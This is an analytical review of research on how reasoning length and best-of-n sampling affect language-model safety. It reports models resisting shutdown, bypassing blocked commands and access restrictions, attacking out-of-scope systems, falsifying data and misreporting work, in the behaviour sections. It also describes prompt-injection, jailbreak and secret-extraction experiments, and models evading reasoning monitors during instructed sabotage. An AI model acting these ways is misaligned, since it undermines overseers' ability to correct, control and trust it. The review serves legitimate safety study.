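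In the simplest tests, the model was told to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and used it to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. One reasoning trace shows how extra reasoning can help the model resist the attack. The model considered answering 42, noticed that the text recommending it was in the section it had to ignore, and then calculated that 66 × 53 is 3,498.

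The researchers also varied how much text the attacker planted. More text made attacks more successful, but for any fixed amount, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. When the model had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions, enough reasoning reduced attack success to zero in most settings. More reasoning also made attacks less successful at getting the model to break a set of unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification for its models. Attackers with access to the model's internal numbers did worse against longer reasoning in nearly every task, although their strongest attacks still worked well at every level of reasoning tested.

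Attack success didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest level of reasoning, succeeded more often with slightly more, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needs some reasoning just to carry out the attacker's instruction. A developer who compared only two budgets could therefore find that more reasoning makes the model either more or less resistant, depending on which two they chose.

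### Harmful requests and human attackers

The results on harmful requests were mixed. In one test, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known attack techniques and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. Safety improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, an automated attacker could revise each request up to 25 times, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

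Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to ambiguity. The automated attacker often ended up asking for information with both harmless and harmful uses. The models' policies may allow answers to such questions, but the grader counted them as failures. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't make up for a missing one. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who does better with more time to think but still needs a clear law.

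They reached this explanation after reading the failed cases, and one could call almost any task ambiguous once reasoning has failed to help. The test on unambiguous rules gives the explanation some independent support, since the same kind of automated attacker did worse there as reasoning increased. But the test doesn't show how many of the harmful answers really were permissible.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They searched for 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

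| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, averages based on 20 successes would have standard errors of roughly two to five attempts. Levels 2 to 4 are therefore indistinguishable, but the difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real. The bottom row may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had succeeded against levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had succeeded against levels 1 to 4. If stronger prompts are needed to succeed against a model that reasons more, level 1 had the harder test.

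This is the most direct evidence on whether resistance measured at one budget holds at another. Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, and a prompt that worked at one level usually failed at another. A company that tested o1-preview at level 5 and deployed it at level 1 would have greatly overestimated its resistance, although attackers succeeded even at level 5 after about two dozen attempts.

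Asking for more reasoning is also different from getting an unusually long trace. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers describe many of these traces as unproductive loops. Some inputs instead made the model reason less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. Operators can monitor for both problems, since unusually short or long reasoning is easy to detect.

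### When the model can't make sense of the input

Reasoning helped little with images, and ambiguity doesn't explain why, because every picture had a correct answer. The pictures came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs whose pixels researchers altered slightly to make models misidentify the contents. At the lowest level of reasoning shown, o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, misidentified 46% of them. At the highest, it misidentified 39%.

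*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. It predicts that extra computation protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model can apply a rule such as "ignore small distortions" only if it understands the distorted picture well enough to reason about it.

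One example uses an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Three vision models each described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from each description alone. A model without adversarial training described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether its reasoning budget was small or large. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but correctly chose the coot with more.

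McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis by attacking the same three models with a program that adjusts an image step by step until the model gives a chosen wrong answer. They averaged the number of steps needed over 12 combinations of image and question. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the program could change each by at most 16 in one version of the attack and 64 in the other. These models have no reasoning mode, so they added computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times.

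| Model | Adversarial training | Limit 16, no instruction | Limit 16, five repeats | Limit 64, no instruction | Limit 64, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | Over 100 | Over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text protected the extensively trained model far more than the others. The lightly trained model also seemed to benefit when the changes were small, which fits the hypothesis because small changes are closer to its training examples. But that gain of about eight steps is uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about seven. The repeated instruction is a poor substitute for reasoning. In the published example, it included the correct answer, that the picture showed a round ball, and a direction to trust the text over the image.

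A second experiment used actual reasoning. The models labelled the Attack-Bard pictures and their unaltered originals, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The first three models chose from 30 labels, and the last two models, which are much larger, chose from 1,000.

| Model | Originals, immediate | Originals, reasoned | Altered, immediate | Altered, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
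| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Reasoning didn't undo the attack in any of the five models McDonald and colleagues tested. It widened the accuracy gap between original and altered pictures from 31.5 to 37.5 percentage points in LLaVA-v1.5, left it at 5.5 points in FARE, and widened it in both large models. McDonald and colleagues stress that reasoning brought a statistically significant gain on altered pictures only in the two adversarially trained models. That contrast is less informative than the gap, because FARE, one of the two, gained 9.5 points and LLaVA-v1.5 gained 6.5, a difference of six pictures. Reasoning made the models better at labelling pictures in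 general, and the adversarially trained ones kept that benefit because the attack had barely affected them.

The last experiment comes closest to changing the reasoning budget. The researchers used budget forcing to set the exact reasoning length of InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. Lengthening its reasoning to thousands of tokens significantly improved performance on altered pictures only after they had adversarially trained the vision encoder, which converts pictures into a form the language model can use. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

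Some versions of the retrained encoder did better on altered pictures from the start but gained little from longer reasoning, so more adversarial training doesn't always make reasoning more useful. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could have.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated OpenAI's approach on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to vary reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They tested the models against prompt injection, attempts to extract a secret from their instructions, and harmful requests. They first judged only the final answer, as OpenAI had, and then the reasoning itself. The table gives approximate resistance, the share of attacks that failed, for the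 examples they highlight.

| Test | Final answer, 100 to 16,000 tokens | Reasoning, 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rises from 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B falls from 90% to below 20% |
| Secret extraction | QwQ-32B rises from 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B falls by about 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stays around 70% | Models fall by 20% to 40% |

The left-hand results agree with OpenAI's. Longer reasoning helped where the prompt told the model plainly what to ignore or protect, and made little difference to harmful requests. The right-hand results go the other way because a longer trace gives the model more chances to write something it shouldn't. Let $p$ be the smallest chance that any given token is harmful, provided that none has been so far. The chance of at least one harmful token in a trace of $L$ tokens is then

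$$\Pr(\text{harmful content}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even without a constant minimum, the risk can't fall as a trace gets longer, because later tokens don't erase earlier ones. The risk for the final answer can fall, because the model can still revise its decision before writing it.

The formula predicts the direction of the curves but not their shape. R1-Qwen-14B failed in about 10% of injection tests after 100 tokens. If the risk had stayed constant and equal across prompts, it would have failed in 65% after 1,000 tokens and nearly all of them well before 16,000. It actually failed in somewhat more than 80% at 16,000, and robustness declined much less on harmful requests. Probably either some prompts carry very little risk at any length, or the risk falls once the model has settled on a safe course.

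How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, and dangerous instructions are as usable there as in the answer. Prompt injection usually aims to change the final output, so Wu and colleagues consider the decline in resistance to it, the steepest in the table, the least worrying in practice.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if a model can use tools while it reasons, because an unsafe action takes effect immediately, even if the model later decides against it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call external programs from within their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000. These models had no built-in ability to call tools, so the result demonstrates the risk but doesn't measure it for real agents.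 Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Fast and slow modes in hybrid models

The distinction between harmful reasoning and harmful answers also affects the largest comparison of reasoning modes. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on five collections of harmful prompts. Ten of the models are hybrids that can use the same weights to answer at once (fast mode) or reason first (slow mode). They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content.

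When the researchers added no further pressure, the hybrids tended to be less safe in slow mode on four of the five collections. The researchers also reported the final answers separately for four hybrids. The table shows attack success on SORRY-Bench, one of the five collections.

| Model | Fast mode | Slow mode, final answer only | Slow mode, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
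| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Slow mode raised average attack success by seven percentage points when the researchers counted harmful reasoning as well as harmful final answers. Final answers account for only 1.5 of those points, and the rest comes from harmful reasoning that ended in a safe answer. Slow mode is therefore much less safe if users can see the reasoning, but only slightly less safe if they can't. Qwen3-32B gave nearly twice as many harmful answers in slow mode, and the Qwen3 models were less safe in that mode on either measure, while GLM-4.5-Air was safer.

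The same split between families appeared when prompts used known attack techniques. Reasoning made GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B, and the two GPT-OSS models more resistant, but it made the Qwen3 models and openPangu-7B more vulnerable.

Li and colleagues' most severe test interfered with the model's own output as well as the user's request, and slow mode was safer for most models. On AdvBench, one of the five collections, GPT-OSS-120B had an attack success rate of 0% in slow mode and 35.2% in fast mode. This was the largest reported difference for the GPT-OSS family, and the difference was as small as 9.5 points on other collections. The fast mode is somewhat artificial, because GPT-OSS normally offers low, medium and high reasoning effort but no setting without reasoning.

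A model that reasons can change course before it gives a harmful answer. Li and colleagues show examples of this, and their figures suggest that it is common. In slow mode under the severe test, nine models produced harmful reasoning in 26.0% of cases on average, harmful answers in 16.6%, and at least one of the two in 32.5%. Both must have occurred in about 10.1% of cases, so roughly three in five harmful reasoning traces still ended in a safe answer. Fast mode has no reasoning stage between the interference and the answer in which the model could correct itself.

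Across all 32 models, slow mode had an average advantage of 5.8 points under the severe test. That figure includes models with only one mode, so part of it may reflect differences between models. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

### Current models at different effort levels

Effort settings differ in how they work as well as in how much reasoning they allow. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow effort keywords, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models trained with different length penalties. GPT-OSS was therefore trained to work at its low setting, but a low budget on Qwen3 may cut off its reasoning in the middle of an argument. Results for "low effort" on one model family may not carry over to another.

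Reasoning effort has the largest effect when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose purpose becomes clear only after the model pieces together information from a long text. In one set of tests, the share of safe responses was 7% at low effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. The model failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Without the long text, the share of safe responses rose only from 72% to 92%, and nearly all of that gain came between low and medium effort. A safety test on short prompts would therefore have greatly underestimated how much low effort reduces the share of safe responses.

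Higher reasoning effort doesn't help against every attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that GPT-OSS was no more resistant at high effort than at low when the attacks targeted its reasoning.

For commercial models, most available comparisons are between two modes of thinking. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often prompt injection succeeded against agents that operate a computer. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% with standard thinking. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 17.8% and 20.0%. Against the newer Mythos Preview, they were 0.43% and 0.39%, which is no meaningful difference. The choice of model and the number of attempts both mattered far more than the amount of thinking. The success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% for a single attempt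 to 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat.

A later result points slightly the other way. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments. With thinking on, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With thinking off and safeguards apparently in place, no attacks succeeded. That 0.5-point difference is too small to show that thinking made the agent less safe, and the safeguards could hide a larger difference in the model itself.

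Attack success rates have since fallen so low that the effect of reasoning effort is hard to measure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. A developer would need thousands of independent tests at each effort level to find out whether low effort doubles a rate that small.

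### What decides the direction of the effect

The effect of reasoning on how a model handles harmful requests seems to depend on why the model would otherwise fail. In the long-context tests at low effort, the model usually pieced the request together but failed to recognise that the result was harmful, and more reasoning made that failure much rarer. The requests in Wu and colleagues' tests were mostly explicit, so the model didn't have to piece them together, and extra reasoning changed almost nothing. When the rule itself is unclear, longer reasoning can lead the model to either comply or refuse.

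That may be why training matters so much for harmful requests. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models can all reason at length, but reasoning tends to lead Qwen3 towards complying and GPT-OSS towards refusing. Models have less room to differ in this way on prompt injection, because the instructions usually state which text to ignore. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found gains from longer reasoning in most of the open models they tested, whatever the models' safety training. The image experiments show that the model must also be able to perceive the input correctly.

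All of this concerns the final answer. If users can see the reasoning, or tools respond to it, each additional token is another opportunity for harm, so a larger budget can make the answer safer but the whole response more dangerous. Consider an agent that reads untrusted web pages and calls tools as it reasons. Cutting its budget could make it easier to deceive but give it fewer chances to act wrongly, so its developers would need to count unsafe actions as well as unsafe answers at each effort level they offer.

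## Reasoning length and other safety-relevant behaviour

Developers also train models to accept shutdown and retraining, to report their work honestly and to respect the limits of a task. Most models answer questions about shutdown and retraining in much the same way however long they reason, but longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to accept shutdown. The main results on honesty and rule-following in OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are for maximum effort, so they don't show how the model behaves at lower effort.

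### Requested and natural reasoning lengths

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. They either asked a model for a specific amount of reasoning or did not specify an amount.

To request longer reasoning, the researchers stated a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the system prompt and told the model in capital letters to use all of it. They also included a keyword that grew stronger with the budget, from "think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high levels. To get answers from Claude without reasoning, they turned off its thinking mode and used a different prompt that began "Don't think." Larger requests led to longer reasoning, but only loosely, so the researchers plotted each result against the average length the models actually wrote.

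This method changes the instructions along with the reasoning length, so comparing no reasoning with some reasoning also compares a model told not to think with one told to think as much as it can.

Comparing answers that naturally vary in length avoids that problem because the prompt stays the same. The researchers gave no budget, drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest answers across all questions with the longest. However, length may be a symptom rather than a cause of poor answers. A confused model may write more, in which case its longest answers would be its worst even if the extra text did no harm.

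Varying the requested budget and comparing answers that naturally differ in length can give opposite results. On a set of logic puzzles, larger requested budgets made four of the nine models more accurate, but all nine were less accurate when their answers were naturally longer. Gema and colleagues present their safety questionnaire results only for requested budgets, so these can't be checked against results from natural variation.

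### Fifteen questionnaires

The questionnaires come from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2023. Gema and colleagues used the human-written versions, which are multiple-choice.

| Subject | Questionnaires | Questions in each |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 953 |
| Retraining towards a less, more or equally helpful, honest and harmless goal | 3 | 309 to 351 |
| Seeking power or wealth | 2 | 985 to 998 |
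| Preferring short-term reward | 1 | 1,000 |
| Coordinating with copies, other versions or other AI systems | 3 | 322 to 410 |
| A decision-theory puzzle about cooperation | 1 | 300 |
| Knowing its own situation, such as being an AI | 4 | 300 to 600 |

The score is the share of answers that fit the desired safety property. Gema and colleagues counted a rise or fall as a trend only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. By that standard, most results were flat or noisy. The researchers focused on shutdown because its trends were clear.

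On the retraining questionnaires, several models scored lower once reasoning was switched on, but their scores then stayed about level as it grew longer. The drop matters for a developer deciding whether to offer a no-reasoning mode, but much less for one choosing between effort levels. The prompt also changed when reasoning was switched on, which may explain some of the drop. The small OpenAI model o3-mini got steadily worse on the short-term reward questionnaire, but the researchers couldn't look for the cause because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning.

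On questions about shutdown, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning grew. The share for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and R1's stayed at 71% to 72%. Nine models and 15 questionnaires make 135 comparisons, and a few of those would show a trend by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for Sonnet 4's 13-point fall, which is more than five times its standard error of about 2.3 points, even if we count only one answer per question. The rise for o3 is only about twice its standard error and could be chance. Choosing the clearest trend is more of a problem when we generalise from it, because one model's answers on one questionnaire are weak evidence about other models or other behaviour.

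### Why Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed

One question asked whether the model was okay with its developers' decision to unplug it after building a better assistant. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Sonnet 4's reasoning included a possible preference for continued existence, gave more weight to users getting the best help, and ended in acceptance. With 16,384 tokens, the reasoning reached the same conclusion but then continued, describing a subtle reluctance in the model's "internal response" and ending with the opposite answer.

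One explanation is that longer reasoning reveals a disposition that doesn't show in short answers. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tends to give a stock denial of any sense of self-preservation. Training could have taught it that denial without changing the underlying preference. Gema and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that extra computation may bring out preferences that short reasoning would not. But in the example, the preference also appeared in the 1,024-token reasoning, so it wasn't completely hidden.

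Longer reasoning could also create the preference. A model told to use 16,384 tokens on a two-option question has to fill them somehow, and once it writes about inner reluctance, it is more likely to do so again. The example fits this well, since the reasoning had already reached acceptance before it continued.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse even on questions that don't involve feelings. In one task, Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant riddle about the probability of each variety, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. In its reasoning traces, the model often came close to the simple answer and then went back to the distracting numbers.

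The model's preference may also stay the same while its interpretation of the forced choice changes. In the unplugging example, the model considered which outcome would be best for users in its short reasoning, but in its long answer it treated the question as one about how it felt. Someone can dread an operation and still consent to it, but a choice between "okay" and "not okay" can't express both. Sonnet 4's other results give this interpretation some support. Its answers about power, wealth and retraining showed no sustained decline, and a general drive for self-preservation would probably have affected at least some of them.

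Part of the fall could reflect less consistent answers. If long reasoning made every choice random, acceptance would drop from 60% to 50% without any new preference. The 47% that Gema and colleagues measured is less than two standard errors below 50%. They asked every question three times at each budget, so their data could show whether individual answers became less stable.

### What would separate the explanations

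The easiest test is to change the questionnaire's options so that the model can choose between feeling reluctant but cooperating, and trying to prevent the shutdown. If longer reasoning moved answers only towards reluctant cooperation, the original result would mostly reflect how the model interpreted the question and would be much less worrying. Reinterpretation could not explain an increase in answers that favoured preventing the shutdown.

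Researchers would then need to find out whether the disposition existed before the reasoning. If it did, it should sometimes affect what the model does on a small budget. They could give the model a task, announce a shutdown halfway through, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown after very little reasoning. If the reasoning creates the disposition, interference should be rare on a small budget and become more common as the reasoning gets longer. Several long traces for the same question should also end in different answers, depending on the path the reasoning took, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for some refusals.

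A probe like the one Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals would be less decisive. Even if it predicted from the prompt which questions end in an objection, it might be detecting questions that tend to lead to long introspection.

The behavioural test matters most because the questionnaires record only what a model writes about itself. Sonnet 4's longer answers often included doubts about whether the preference was real or simulated, and they tended to describe it as a wish to keep helping users. These answers do not show that the model would resist an actual shutdown.

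### Honesty and rule-following at maximum effort

Current safety reports include more direct tests of conduct, which usually give a model a task and a tempting way to break a rule. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model failed three tests at maximum effort, without the deployed product's protections.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
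|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Working around an access restriction or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an out-of-scope system to cheat on a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

Astra was also more honest. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often. The text of the report gives these results only at maximum effort, as it does for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose results OpenAI added later in September.

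The effort level at which a model behaves worst may depend on the type of misbehaviour, so a model that does well at maximum effort could still do badly at medium. Cheating on the hacking task is probably most common at maximum effort, because the forbidden shortcut takes a lot of work and a model that gives up early may never try it. A lower rate of cheating at low effort could therefore reflect less persistence rather than better judgment. False reports could be more common at low effort, because a model that skips a check, as Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to do at low effort, may still report that it ran one.

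Comparisons between models can also depend on the reasoning setting. OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors. Astra's improvement over Sol was largest at very low reasoning settings, so a comparison made only at high effort would have understated the improvement.

The report gives no effort level for some agentic tests. The UK's AI Security Institute set Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope, but this often didn't stop it from attacking. It also often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute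 doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

In the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares models rather than effort levels. It describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows system prompt instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. However, it is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

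Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the report on the newer Mythos 5.2 covers impossible tasks, honesty and goal-guarding. Goal-guarding means behaving a certain way in training to protect one's current goals from change. It would be worth testing at several effort levels, because a model that reasons only briefly has less room to work out how its answers might affect its training.

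### More reasoning, more remarks about being tested

Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, measured how often the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested. This happened in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level, xhigh, and in 50.6% at the highest, max.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a suspicious remark, so the rise doesn't have to mean that Astra became more suspicious. If every token had the same small chance of starting such a remark, a third more reasoning would be enough to produce the whole increase.

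The rise still makes the results at maximum effort harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considers low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

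### Detecting misbehaviour at low effort

Lowering the reasoning budget can make misconduct harder to detect, even if misconduct doesn't become more common. Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to look for signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning. OpenAI tested this kind of monitoring at several effort levels. The monitor saw the model's reasoning, its actions or both, and had to work out, for example, whether a coding agent had cheated.

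Monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Monitors that read only the reasoning caught less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, though the difference narrowed as the reasoning grew. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and Astra more often writes almost none.

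Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem everywhere. In one set of health questions, information added by the testers changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. This failure of honesty persisted in longer traces, so the monitor struggled to detect the influence even in those.

Shorter reasoning is also easier for a model to control. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions about their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

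In another test, OpenAI told the models to secretly commit sabotage during ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning, particularly at lower effort and when it had step-by-step instructions. A specialised monitor that also saw its actions caught almost every attempt. The case for monitoring actions as well is therefore stronger when a developer lowers the reasoning budget.

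## Drawing many answers instead of one

When a developer or user draws several answers and keeps one, the kept answer can be very different from the single answers seen in testing, even though the model's single answers haven't changed. Keeping the answer that a reward model rates highest usually improves quality at first, but with too many answers the result can be worse than a single draw. The more times a user retries for a harmful answer, the more likely they are to get one. How much retrying helps them depends on whether a few requests cause most of the failures, which the average failure rate for single answers doesn't show.

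### How best-of-n changes the answers

Rank all the answers a model might give to one request by their reward, and let $u$ be the share of its ordinary answers that score below a given answer. If we ignore ties, an ordinary answer is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n turns the model's distribution $\pi$ into

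$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely. With $n = 100$, the very best answers become 100 times as likely and a median answer almost never appears.

The win rate is the probability that the selected answer scores higher than one further ordinary answer. All $n+1$ answers come from the same distribution, so the extra one is the best with probability $1/(n+1)$. The selected answer therefore wins with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 94% for $n = 16$ and 99% for $n = 100$. This holds for any reward model, even one that scores answers at random, so a high win rate according to the reward model that did the selecting is no evidence that the answers improved.

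The KL divergence from the original model is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. For those answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 16$ and 3.62 at $n = 100$. Ties make the true distance smaller, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. The KL penalty in preference tuning doesn't limit this distance, because it applies to the model's single answers and the selection happens afterwards.

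Selection can also make tuning matter less even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that tuning raises the share of good answers from 50% to 90%, and that a perfect selector returns a good answer whenever at least one of eight is good. The untuned model then gives a good answer 99.6% of the time, and the tuned model nearly 100% of the time. The gain from tuning shrinks from 40 points to 0.4, so the retained gain is 1%.

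### Selection finds the reward model's errors

Best-of-n selects the answer that the reward model scores highest, and some unusually high scores are mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n answers is flawed, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. Suppose also that flawed answers have a true quality of 0, and that the others are scored correctly and spread evenly in true quality from 0 to 1. The average true quality of the selected answer is then $0.99^n \times n/(n+1)$.

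| Answers drawn | Win rate by the same reward model | KL (nats) | Flawed answer returned | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.40 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.62 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at about ten answers and is lower from 69 answers on than for a single answer, even though the reward model's score keeps rising throughout. A developer who tested this reward model on ordinary answers would find it right 99% of the time and might reasonably trust it.

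Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and selected answers with the smaller ones. For best-of-n, the gain according to the large model followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each small reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance. If the peak were at $d = 2$, the best choice would be about 150 answers, and it would take about 24 million to lose the whole gain. The single flaw in the table causes a much sharper fall, so the law is better read as a summary of their experiments than as a guarantee that overoptimisation sets in slowly.

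### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how many answers a developer should draw when the reward model is imperfect. Their result depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's error $\varepsilon$, the root mean square difference between its scores and true quality on the original model's ordinary answers. The other is coverage, which measures how readily the original model produces the answers we want:

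$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal distribution over answers, and a smaller $C$ means better coverage. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and $\pi^*$ is the model's distribution restricted to correct answers, every correct answer is 20 times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the model, so $C$ is 20.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough answers for the bound to apply, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most about

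$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term shrinks with $n$ because a larger draw is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because selection can make any answer up to $n$ times as likely, including the ones that the reward model misjudges. The mean squared error on selected answers can therefore be up to $n$ times as large, and the typical error up to $\sqrt{n}$ times. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the shortfall really does grow at nearly this rate.

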